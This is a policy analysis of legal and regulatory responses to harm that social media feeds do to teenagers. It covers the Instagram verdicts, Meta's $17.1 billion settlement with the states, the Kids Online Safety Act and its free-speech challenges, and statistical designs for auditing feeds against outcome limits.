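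The verdict form doesn't mention individual features either. Jurors had to decide whether Meta was negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram", so nobody can tell whether they blamed infinite scroll, notifications, recommendations or all of them together, or which safer design they had in mind for comparison. An engineer at another company who reads the verdict will learn that Instagram was unsafe for this user but not what to change. One fairly safe response is to add a prominent warning, because failure to warn was half of the case. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. A warning might have helped that family, though it wouldn't change the feed.

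### New Mexico's verdict and the states' settlement

In the same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had harmed children's mental health and safety in violation of state law, and the company faces $375 million in penalties. The plaintiff was the state, so the case did not depend on showing what caused one child's illness. The penalties are more than sixty times the award in Los Angeles, but a penalty for breaking a law is no better a measure of how much harm a feed did.

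A much larger group of states settled. They had accused Meta of using features that encouraged compulsive use by minors, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. A trial on four states' claims began on 18 August 2026 and ended with a settlement in its second week. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), the court entered the judgment on 26 August, the day the settlement was announced, so Meta's deadlines run from the next day.

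The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18.

| Term | What it changes | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day by default, which only a parent can lift | Amount of use | Time logs |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, which only a parent can lift | Time of use | Time logs |
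| No notifications at night or in school hours by default | Prompts to return | Delivery records |
| No counts of likes or reactions, and no cosmetic-surgery filters | Social comparison | The app itself |
| Option of a feed that is not personalised | Ranking | Whether the option works and who uses it |
| Existing content safety measures kept, reviewed and improved | Possibly ranking | Depends on what counts as an improvement |
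| 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content answered within six hours | Moderation | Response times |
| Better detection of users under 18 and removal of those under 13 | Who gets the protections | Error rates of the age checks |

Only the optional feed clearly changes how posts are ranked. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes this feed as chronological. The feed will do little for teenagers whose illness makes them want more of a topic, and users who switch to it will still follow any accounts that the algorithm led them to. The ban on displaying likes doesn't appear to stop Meta from using likes to rank posts.

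None of the listed terms is an outcome duty. The two-hour limit comes closest because it caps exposure for every teenager whose parents leave it on, but it applies equally to videos on any subject. A teenager who spent ten seconds on each video could watch as many on Instagram as Nasca did on TikTok, with the same share of sad ones, and stay within the limit.

The target for answering reports is specific enough that Meta could fail to meet it, but it measures how quickly Meta responds. According to Arturo Béjar's figures, Instagram's users reported only 1% of their bad experiences. If that is still true of teenagers, Meta could meet the target by answering reports on 0.9% of those experiences. The settlement also requires a better reporting tool, which may raise the share reported, but judging Meta on response times gives it no reason to want more reports.

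An independent auditor will oversee compliance. According to California's summary, the auditor will have broad access to information, report regularly and be free to take concerns to the attorneys general. As described, these powers compare well with those of researchers who apply for data under EU law. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta keeps to the terms, and the listed terms don't require anyone to measure whether teenagers see fewer harmful posts or feel any better. Meta could therefore comply fully until its obligations expire after ten years without anyone learning whether the terms had helped teenagers in either way.

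The financial terms also favour limits on time over changes to ranking. Calvert explains that Meta is holding back about $5.3 billion unless Google and TikTok adopt similar daily limits, night-time blocks and age checks, and each pay a similar sum. If they do, Meta's default limit falls to one hour and its night-time block grows to nine hours. Google and TikTok could meet all of these conditions without changing how they rank videos. Meta said in a statement on the deal that its limits "will only be truly effective" if its competitors match them. This is a reasonable argument for involving them, because a teenager whom Instagram locks out after two hours can open TikTok.

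Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the $17.1 billion sum "peanuts". Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. Spread over ten years, the sum is about 0.85% of that revenue each year. Calvert reports that other critics call the deal regulation through litigation, because some of its terms might not survive a free speech challenge if a legislature imposed them. Meta accepted the terms voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether they would survive such a challenge.

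A settlement binds only the company that signs it. Alabama is one of the 47 states in the deal with Meta, but it settled with TikTok separately. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the Meta deal also leaves thousands of suits by individuals and school districts in place. EPIC complains that the deal does not address the data practices behind the harm.

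### What a lawsuit can add to an audit

Lawsuits have produced some of the best evidence on feeds, including TikTok's review of Nasca's account, its staff's messages about placebo groups and Instagram's survey of bad experiences. A company decides what goes into its risk report under the DSA, but in a lawsuit the other side can demand documents that the company would rather keep private and can question its executives under oath. Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri both testified in Los Angeles. The evidence that the public heard at that trial will remain public even if Meta wins its appeal against the verdict.

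These documents are a biased sample, however, because each side shows the jury the ones that help its case. A worrying email may be typical of a company's research or a rare exception. Courts also keep many documents sealed, including the Nasca review. Settlements can also keep evidence from the public, as when the states settled with Meta before testing the rest of their evidence in front of a jury.

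A trial also examines one person's history far more closely than any experiment does. K.G.M.'s jury heard about a month of argument and evidence, including the rival explanation. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed on the verdict, which included no estimate of how large the effect was or how uncertain they were. The suit was one of three planned test cases in California. If 60% of juries would find for the plaintiff in such cases, all three trials would end the same way only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Even a full set of verdicts would therefore be weak evidence of how often feeds harm people.

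K.G.M. first used YouTube about fourteen years before the verdict, and the companies have changed their ranking systems many times in that time. A jury can decide whether the products she used as a child were negligently designed, but its verdict doesn't show whether today's feed is safer, and the trial won't be repeated to check. A regulator that wanted to know would have to measure the same thing at intervals, using the same definitions.

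Damages give companies a reason to act before a regulator tells them to. If 3,000 other people each won as much from Meta as K.G.M. did, the company would owe $12.6 billion. But companies may respond partly by doing less research into harm instead of changing their designs, because a study that finds harm can later help to prove malice. Kuhl found substantial evidence of a "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety when upholding the punitive damages, according to the plaintiff's lawyers in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). A company that never studies whether its product causes harm can still lose on negligence, since the jury may decide that it should have known. But it will probably find it easier to avoid punitive damages, which were half of the award in Los Angeles.

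## The Kids Online Safety Act and the free speech objection

K.G.M. could sue only after she had been hurt. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill in the US Congress, would let a regulator act earlier by giving platforms a duty of care towards minors, as the British and Australian laws do. Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who questioned TikTok about its holdout, wrote the bill. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House of Representatives. Opponents argue that such a duty violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

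### The duty in the Senate bill

The Senate's commerce committee approved an amended text by voice vote on 5 August 2026. Platforms would have to "exercise reasonable care" when they create and introduce design features, so as to prevent or reduce certain harms to people under 17, according to Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The duty covers social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. It lists these harms:

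- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour;
- depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable" and related to compulsive use;
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use;
- severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs, alcohol and gambling, and financial harm from deception.

The details below come from the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) as introduced, and the committee may have changed some of them. The bill defines use as compulsive if it is persistent and repetitive and significantly affects a major life activity, such as sleeping or eating. Because depression counts only if it is related to compulsive use, the bill leaves out some context-dependent harm. In the first section's example, a viewer watched 300 similar videos in a week, a little over twenty minutes a day. If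 those videos made a 15-year-old depressed without disrupting the rest of her life, her depression would fall outside the bill's list of harms. An eating disorder would count no matter how little time she had spent watching.

A platform is responsible only if a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the design feature contributed to it. The feature need not be the main cause. Meta's study of body dissatisfaction would help show that the harm was foreseeable, but it would be weaker evidence that a design feature contributed, because it could not establish whether the posts or the distress came first.

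A "design feature" is anything that encourages minors to use a platform more often, for longer or more actively. The bill's examples include infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommenders based on personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would enforce the duty. State attorneys general could enforce other parts of the bill but not the duty, and families would get no new right to sue.

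Another clause would require a parent's verifiable consent before a platform did market research on a minor. If courts treated A/B tests as market research, a company could not secretly put a 16-year-old in a holdout, as TikTok did with Chase Nasca. But surveys like Instagram's would reach only teenagers whose parents had agreed, and would probably miss those who hide their problems from their parents. This would make it harder to collect some of the best evidence on whether a platform had met its duty.

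### The House version and the bill's prospects

On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes its own version of KOSA without the duty of care. The vote was 267 to 117, as Axios reported in *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill exceeded by 11 votes. The procedure allows no floor amendments, so nobody could propose restoring the duty.

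| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in design | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| Eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression, compulsive use | Included | Left out |
| Violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, financial deception | Included | Included |
| Services covered | Social media, games, messaging, streaming | Mainly social media |
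| Knowledge that a user is a minor | Actual, or fairly implied by the circumstances | Knew or should have known |
| Who enforces the main obligation | FTC (text as introduced) | FTC and state attorneys general |

The House bill would still let minors switch off personalised recommendations or limit categories of them, and it would make platforms offer ways to limit features that encourage compulsive use. It would also require a yearly independent audit. The auditor would describe the safeguards and how the platform handles reports of harm, but the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no test of what minors see.

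Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill* suggests House Republicans thought a softer bill had a better chance in their chamber. Blackburn told the Senate committee that the House version was "toothless" and that the Senate would not accept it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). The White House complicated matters by tying children's safety to its plan to override state AI laws, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

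Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers agree on a text before 3 January 2027, KOSA's supporters will have to start again. A new Congress might not restore the duty of care, because the House text without it had support from both parties. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) reported that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the responsible House committee, had agreed to that text. Before the midterm elections, IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* predicted that the bill would lose Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. But the Senate bill has 75 cosponsors from both parties, so some version will probably return.

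The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would require large social media companies to take reasonable care in designing, testing and running their recommendation algorithms to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death. Injured users and their families could sue, and Section 230 would not protect a company that had breached this duty. The bill exempts chronological feeds and search results. It would cover self-harm and suicide, but a teenager with depression and no physical injury would have no claim. It was not among the bills that the commerce committee took up in August.

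### The constitutional argument

The case against a duty of care for feeds has four premises:

1. Ranking posts is an editorial choice, which the First Amendment protects.
2. A company cannot prevent depression or eating disorders without judging what posts are about.
3. "Reasonable care" is too vague for a company to know what the law requires.
4. Companies will therefore suppress lawful posts, including ones that help vulnerable users.

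Whether the law survives a free speech challenge depends largely on how strictly a court examines it. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that a law restricting speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A law that restricts speech without regard to content faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. If a law doesn't restrict speech at all, the government needs only a conceivable rational basis for it.

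### Is ranking a form of speech?

The Supreme Court accepted much of the first premise in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' ability to remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards, as Facebook does in its main feed. But the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws covered. It also left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

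Real feeds reflect both a company's own standards and its predictions about the user. TikTok applies its own standards when it removes videos that break its rules and limits repetition on certain themes. In the first section's example, however, 2.50 of the 2.54 points that put the diet video at the top of user B's feed came from B's expected viewing time. The company chose how much weight to give viewing time, and it could call that an editorial decision. But it uses the same weight for videos about cooking and politics, so it isn't expressing an opinion about dieting.

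The Ninth Circuit appeals court took up this question in September 2025, in NetChoice's challenge to a California law that bars personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent. The judges refused to block that rule. They thought whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, and NetChoice had not shown that most of the feeds the law covered were expressive. They did block a rule against showing minors the number of likes on a post, because it restricted particular content. Meta later accepted a similar rule in its settlement with the states.

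A company can still challenge the California law with evidence about its own feed. It would have to explain how its ranking works, and calling the ranked feed its own speech could weaken its Section 230 defence, at least in courts that follow *Anderson*. Users also have a right to receive lawful speech, so a court may protect a feed even if the ranking is not expressive. A rule that does not restrict search or followed accounts interferes less with that right.

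### Can a company prevent illness without judging posts?

David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that KOSA would let the government decide which protected speech is dangerous to minors and make platforms responsible for preventing that harm (quoted in Liu 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Courts have been wary of laws that specify which content is harmful. A Mississippi law requires platforms to check ages and make reasonable efforts to limit minors' exposure to material that promotes self-harm or eating disorders, among other things. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the law stay in force while the case against it continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

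KOSA's supporters answer that the duty applies to design features. A company can switch off autoplay at midnight without knowing what the next video is about. The judge in K.G.M.'s case also distinguished between design and content in a pretrial order in November 2025 (Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles, 2025). The judge allowed Meta to argue to the jury that content had caused K.G.M.'s injuries, but also let her go to trial on her evidence that features which drew her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor in those injuries.

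This answer works well for compulsive use but less well for eating disorders, where the harm may come from seeing hundreds of diet videos, even if the user spends little time on the feed each day. A company would normally have to identify those videos to limit them, and a regulator who demanded the limit would be choosing which subject to restrict.

A cap on repetition that ignores the theme would avoid some of this difficulty. If a teenager watches 200 videos a day and no group of similar videos may exceed 15% of the feed, she could see at most 30 about dieting. The same limit would apply to cooking videos. The software could group videos that people tend to watch together, so nobody would have to decide what a video means. The cap would annoy many healthy users and might cut off someone who relies on recovery videos, but it is more likely to count as content-neutral than a limit on sad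 videos.

It would be harder to prove a breach without referring to content. To show that a company could have foreseen an eating disorder, the FTC would want studies like Meta's, in which researchers labelled posts by subject. A judge might accept a neutral remedy and still object that the government had chosen its target because of what the posts contained.

### Does "reasonable care" tell an engineer what to do?

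A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and courts usually demand more precision from laws that affect speech. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, told the Senate committee that KOSA and related bills relied on vague and inconsistent standards.

Courts have recently accepted this argument against similar state laws. Arkansas required platforms to ensure that their practices did not evoke "any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in a minor. A federal judge blocked that rule in December 2025 as probably too vague, because whether a company had broken the law depended on how individual users reacted. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, also citing vagueness, upheld a block on parts of another California law, including a ban on using children's data in ways "materially detrimental" to their well-being.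 The Arkansas ruling makes it especially hard to regulate context-dependent harm, which by definition depends on how individual users react.

Supporters can reply that reasonable care has been the standard in negligence law for well over a century. Drivers and doctors are held to it, and the jury in Los Angeles applied it to Instagram. KOSA is also milder than the Arkansas rule, because a company that took reasonable care would not be liable merely because one user became ill. As introduced, the bill would require the FTC to publish guidance within 18 months on identifying design features and testing whether safeguards work. But this guidance would not bind the FTC or the courts, so following it would not protect a company the way Ofcom's code does.

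The reply is fairly convincing for obvious failures, such as ignoring an internal study that found serious harm. It is weaker for ordinary ranking decisions. For instance, an engineer can't tell from the bill whether it would be reasonable to launch the change described in the first section, which helped 98% of users slightly and hurt the other 2% much more. A jury could decide afterwards, but different juries might disagree.

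### Would recovery videos disappear too?

Biometric Update reports that critics of earlier versions of the bill warned that companies would over-censor posts about mental health, sexuality and gender identity. This is more likely when a platform's classifier often confuses harmful posts with helpful ones, such as videos that promote eating disorders with videos about recovery.

| Classifier setting | Harmful videos hidden | Recovery videos hidden |
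|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 360 of 400 | 180 of 600 |
| Strict | 392 of 400 | 360 of 600 |

Moving from the moderate setting to the strict one hides 32 more harmful videos and 180 more recovery videos. A company that expects fines for showing harmful videos but none for hiding recovery videos will choose the strict setting, even if its users would be better off with the moderate one.

The bill contains two protections against this. It would not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content or from reaching information about preventing the listed harms, and the government could not enforce the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. These clauses would help a company that kept recovery videos available, but they would not oblige it to recommend them. The viewpoint clause might also backfire. A video that praises an eating disorder differs in viewpoint from one that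 urges recovery. If the FTC may not treat them differently, a cautious company could demote all videos about eating disorders.

A careful drafter could reduce the danger by counting the loss of recovery videos as a failure too. The company would then have a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake. But a court might see an order to promote recovery videos as forcing the company to speak.

The House bill drops the duty but still faces this criticism. Before the vote, Joe Mullin argued in Techdirt that the bill's complicated rules would push companies to check everyone's age and to follow government-directed moderation policies. Both versions include a clause stating that they do not require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies might use it anyway to be sure of complying.

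### Which duties could survive in court

State laws on children and social media had "largely failed" by January 2026, according to *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress* (Sieff, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by a law firm that has represented NetChoice. Laws about design have a more mixed record.

Restrictions on named features probably have the best chance of surviving a free speech challenge, because a court can treat them as content-neutral or as not restricting speech. Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts on platforms that use certain features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let the state enforce the law during the appeal, finding that it would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. Broader limits on access are more likely to fail. In February 2026 a federal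 judge blocked a Virginia law that limited under-16s to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent changed the setting.

A duty to offer user controls also seems fairly safe from the free speech objection, since each user decides what to change and the company can keep its usual feed for everyone else. But the controls may not help much in practice. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found some platforms' child safety features did not work as described, and people whose illness makes them want diet videos may never use the controls.

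Courts should uphold disclosure rules that require plain facts, such as how many minors use the app after midnight, but may strike down rules that require opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that companies report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content, partly because it pressed them to censor content for the state. US lawmakers could therefore find it hard to require a risk assessment like the one TikTok writes under the DSA.

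No American court seems to have ruled on a duty to keep a measured outcome below a limit. Stating the limit as a number would answer much of the vagueness objection. Florida's law already uses numbers to determine which platforms it covers. A platform is covered only if at least 10% of its daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more a day on it. A legislator could turn a similar figure into a limit that platforms must not exceed.

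A limit's chances in court would depend heavily on what it measures. Hours of use after midnight can be counted without looking at any posts, so a limit on them has a reasonable chance of surviving. A limit on sad videos singles out a subject and would probably face strict scrutiny. Asking teenagers whether the feed made them feel worse avoids labelling posts, but a limit based on their answers may face the same problem, because the Supreme Court has held that listeners' reactions to speech are not a content-neutral reason to restrict it. The measures most likely to survive are therefore the ones least related to the content of Chase Nasca's feed.

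## What a testable outcome standard would have to specify

If a legislature still wanted to limit harm itself and found a constitutional way to do so, it would have to write a limit that someone can test. "Feeds must not harm vulnerable users" leaves open what counts as harm, what to compare the feed with, and how sure a court must be. A testable standard has to specify at least eight things. The middle column of this table fills them in for an invented rule.

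| Element | Example | If the law leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of users who say the feed harmed them in the past month | The company picks a narrow measure |
| Population | Teenagers whom a screening survey identified as vulnerable before the test | The average over everyone hides the harm |
| Comparison feed | The version a holdout group has kept for 12 months | The company compares its feed with a worse one |
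| Permitted difference | 2 percentage points | Nobody knows how much harm is too much |
| Sampling | 4,000 randomly chosen vulnerable users on each feed | The test is too small to detect anything |
| Who measures | An auditor whom the regulator chooses and the company pays | The company marks its own work |
| Burden of proof | On the company or on the regulator | Nobody knows who wins if the result is unclear |
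| Consequence of failure | A deadline to fix the feed, then a fine | The company can ignore the result |

The permitted difference has to be greater than zero because every survey has random error. With a limit of zero, a company whose feed did no extra harm could almost never prove it, however many people it surveyed. How far above zero to set the limit is a value judgement. Among a million vulnerable teenagers, a limit of 2 percentage points would allow up to 20,000 more to report harm.

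The standard would have to specify a comparison feed, and last year's version is not enough on its own. Keeping a holdout group on that version shows only whether the past year's changes increased harm. If the standard allowed each version to do 2 points more harm than the one before, harm could rise by 10 points in five years without a breach. A feed that was dangerous from the start could pass every year without changing. A legislator could prevent this by also requiring a comparison with a fixed reference, such as a simple feed with strict limits on repetition.

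### A number Meta has had to meet

Meta's advertising software has already had to meet a numerical standard. In June 2022 the company settled a US government case accusing it of discriminating in the delivery of housing advertisements. The settlement limits how far the users who see an advertisement can differ, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, from the users eligible to see it. The Justice Department calls this difference variance.

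At first, the variance by sex had to be 10% or less for at least 82.6% of advertisements. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's figures, found that Meta reached 89.7%. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023), the requirement rose to 91.7% during 2023, and the court's oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse was still confirming compliance for the summer of 2024. The fine was only $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The continuing measurement therefore probably mattered more to Meta than the fine.

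The case shows that a company can agree to a limit, measure itself against it and let an outsider check the result. But the limit applied to exposure, which Meta logs for every advertisement, and the discrimination at issue was already illegal. A limit on reported harm would depend on users' answers and on knowing which users are vulnerable. Meta could improve even the housing measure without helping anyone, by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group to narrow a gap.

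### Holdouts, surveys and an outside monitor

Courts could order measurement of this kind when a social media company loses or settles a lawsuit. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, set out how, after a review of nearly 100 earlier settlements and orders. Their framework comes from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, with Tech Justice Law and a research centre at the University of Southern California. Its main proposals on measurement are these:

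- The company keeps a universal holdout, a group of users who get no design changes for at least 12 months.
- Independent researchers survey users repeatedly over the years, without relying on the company for data.
- An outside monitor supervises audits, inspects internal records, interviews staff and has a say in what the company measures.

A universal holdout can reveal harm that ordinary A/B tests miss. Suppose a company makes ten changes in a year and each raises reported harm by 0.2 points. Each change might look harmless in its own test, but the holdout would show a difference of 2 points.

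Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, work out the design in more detail. They would exempt from the holdout any changes that would be unethical to withhold, so that companies would not repeat TikTok's decision to withhold its safety change. The holdout would then not show the effect of the safety changes, but it would still show whether the rest of the year's changes did harm. They would also survey extra people from the groups most at risk, including the heaviest 1% or even 0.1% of users.

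Chapman and colleagues cite several precedents for outside supervision. The 1998 tobacco settlement set aside more than $50 million for oversight. American police departments have paid for monitors under civil rights settlements, with uneven results. Opioid manufacturers had to stop linking pay to sales volume, much as a social media company might have to stop rewarding staff for raising overnight use. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to test its system every year for accuracy and demographic bias. These cases show that courts can order monitoring and testing, but they are weaker evidence that monitoring reduces harm. Lubin and colleagues cite serious concerns that the tobacco settlement did too little to curb harm from smoking.

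Chapman and colleagues say a court order would also require measurements that companies are now abandoning to limit their legal risk. They think attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to supervise this measurement, because it takes years. The framework is deliberately flexible and leaves open how much more harm the current feed may do than the holdout. Legislators who don't want to wait for a lawsuit can borrow draft clauses from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, though these are not a complete bill.

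### A model law for independent audits

A Harvard group that works on preventing eating disorders has written a complete bill for American states, based on the housing settlement (Costello, Almassian and colleagues, 2024, *How to Hold Social Media Platforms Accountable*). A new office under the state's attorney general would decide, with expert advice, which harms to children to measure. It would assign each platform an auditor from an approved list, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. The auditor would measure how far the platform's algorithms may cause those harms, and the public could read the results, apart from trade secrets.

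The platform could then choose whether to agree to benchmarks for reducing the harm. If it agreed and missed them, it would have to explain why and submit a plan. The maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation applies only to failures to register or to report fully, honestly and on time. If the platform refused benchmarks, the attorney general could still use the audit as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

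Costello and colleagues made the benchmarks optional to protect the law from a free speech challenge. Measuring harm doesn't restrict what a platform shows, but an order to reduce that harm might. They think mandatory benchmarks would probably survive a challenge too, because the aim is to protect children and because users could still search for the content. That seems optimistic, given how American courts treat rules based on people's reactions to speech.

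One suggested measure is to count the users whom the algorithm leads from posts about body image to posts that promote eating disorders, and to compare adolescents with users of all ages. This would show whether adolescents are affected more than others, but not whether a different ranking would have protected them. A platform could also close the gap by making adults' feeds worse. Comparing two feeds for the same kind of user avoids both problems.

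The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to social media, algorithm accountability, and transparency* (2025) follows the model closely. It would raise the maximum penalty to $500,000 but still apply it only to registration and reporting. In March 2026 the bill was before the state Senate's Committee on Ways and Means, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. It would require monthly audits unless the new office decided otherwise, which is often enough to count harmful posts but leaves too little time between audits to measure most effects on health.

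### Checking a feed against a baseline

An auditor can avoid defining harm altogether by checking how far the ranking departs from what the user signed up for. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose that each user's feed should stay close to a baseline feed, such as a random selection of posts from the accounts the user follows. The audit works like this:

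1. The auditor invents a user, with a viewing history and a list of followed accounts.
2. The platform produces two feeds for this user, one from its ranking system and one from the baseline. The auditor sees the feeds but not the code.
3. The auditor shuffles the two feeds, so as not to know which is which, and estimates the same features of each, such as the share of posts about dieting.
4. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the platform fails. Otherwise the auditor repeats the test with another invented user, and the platform has to pass for every one.

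With a single feature, the platform fails if

(θ₁ − θ₂)² × I ≥ (2/m) × c

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares in the two feeds, and m is the number of posts in each. I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one post reveals the share. For a share θ, it equals 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The cut-off c is 3.84 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The auditor calculates the left side twice, using I from each feed in turn, and fails the platform if either result is too large.

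Suppose the baseline feed has 10 diet posts out of 100. The right side is 0.077, and the baseline's I is 11.1. A ranked feed with 18 diet posts gives 0.08² × 11.1 = 0.071 and passes, but one with 20 gives 0.10² × 11.1 = 0.111 and fails. With 1,000 posts in each feed, the test would be stricter and would fail a ranked feed with 13% diet posts.

The audit guarantees that if both feeds are long and follow the same pattern, the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the platform fails on one invented user, is at most the accepted risk. When the auditor measures only one feature, no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm risk is better at detecting a real difference. For several features, and for the working version that has to estimate I from the data, the guarantee is only approximate.

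Cen and colleagues interpret a pass to mean that, under mild conditions, nobody could confidently tell from a user's later decisions which of the two feeds that user had seen. A platform that complies could still add suggested posts, and in some conditions it would lose no revenue. The audit needs no health data and no judgement about which posts are harmful, which should help it in American courts.

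But the audit compares a user's ranked feed with a baseline, the posts from the accounts they follow, and doesn't test any outcome. If 60% of the posts from the accounts a girl follows are about dieting, a feed with 60% passes, and a feed that cuts the share to 20% to protect her fails. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that people's own choices can lead to bad outcomes, and they recommend additional rules. The test also treats posts as independent draws, so it can't distinguish twenty sad videos in a row from twenty scattered through the feed. The baseline may also reflect the algorithm's influence, since users keep following accounts that it suggested.

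### When neither side can prove its case

Suppose an auditor applies the invented rule. Of 4,000 vulnerable users on the current feed, 440 (11%) report harm, compared with 400 of 4,000 (10%) in the holdout. The difference is 1 point, which is below the limit of 2, but a different sample would have given a different result. The standard error is

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 4,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0069

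so the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.3 points. The feed may do no extra harm, or it may exceed the limit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats audits as hypothesis tests, in which the starting assumption determines who has to prove what. Here the interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points, so the regulator can't show that the difference is above 2 points, and the platform can't show that it is below 2. The platform therefore wins if the law presumes compliance, because the regulator has the burden of proof, and loses if the law presumes a breach, because the burden is then on the platform.

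How often this deadlock occurs depends on the true difference. The table gives approximate chances for a test of this size.

| True extra harm on the current feed | Platform proves compliance | Regulator proves a breach | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 1 point | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| 2 points | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 3 points | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| 4 points | 0% | 79% | 21% |

A platform that exceeded the limit by a full point would pass about 70% of the time if the regulator had to prove a violation, and one that was a full point below the limit would fail just as often if it had to prove compliance.

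The burden of proof also affects how much evidence a company wants to exist. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes this point about a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software but doesn't specify whether employers are presumed to comply. If they are, they gain by handing over as little data as possible. A feed company that had to prove compliance would want a large survey. If its true figure were 1 point, surveying about 14,700 users on each feed would give it an 80% chance of proving compliance. A large platform could afford a survey of that size, but it may be impossible for a small one.

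More answers would probably help an auditor more than access to the ranking code. Goyal (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that data and computing power matter more for traditional fairness audits, while access to the model matters more for detecting lies and manipulation. Comparing harm between two groups of users is closer to a fairness audit. But the answers have to come from a random sample. A search for difficult cases can prove that a fault exists, but it can't measure average performance or certify that there are no faults (*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, 2026). Test accounts that seek out long runs of sad videos have the same limitation.

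A sensible compromise would match the consequence to what has been proved. A platform that couldn't prove compliance would have to run a larger test or adopt an extra safeguard, but the regulator could fine it only after proving a breach. In the example, the company would have to survey more people but would pay no fine.

The law would also have to limit the number of tests or require stronger evidence of a breach in each one. A platform exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrongly found in breach in each test. If auditors tested for the six kinds of harm in the Massachusetts bill every month, they would run 72 tests a year. A platform at the limit on all six would then have an 84% chance of at least one false finding, if the tests were independent.

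### Passing without reducing harm

A company that knows the survey question can try to improve the answers, for example by showing cheerful videos just before the survey appears. It could also neglect the holdout's software so that slow loading and unfixed bugs make the current feed look good by comparison. Or it could choose a definition that makes its results look better, as Meta did when it counted only rule-breaking posts in its prevalence figures.

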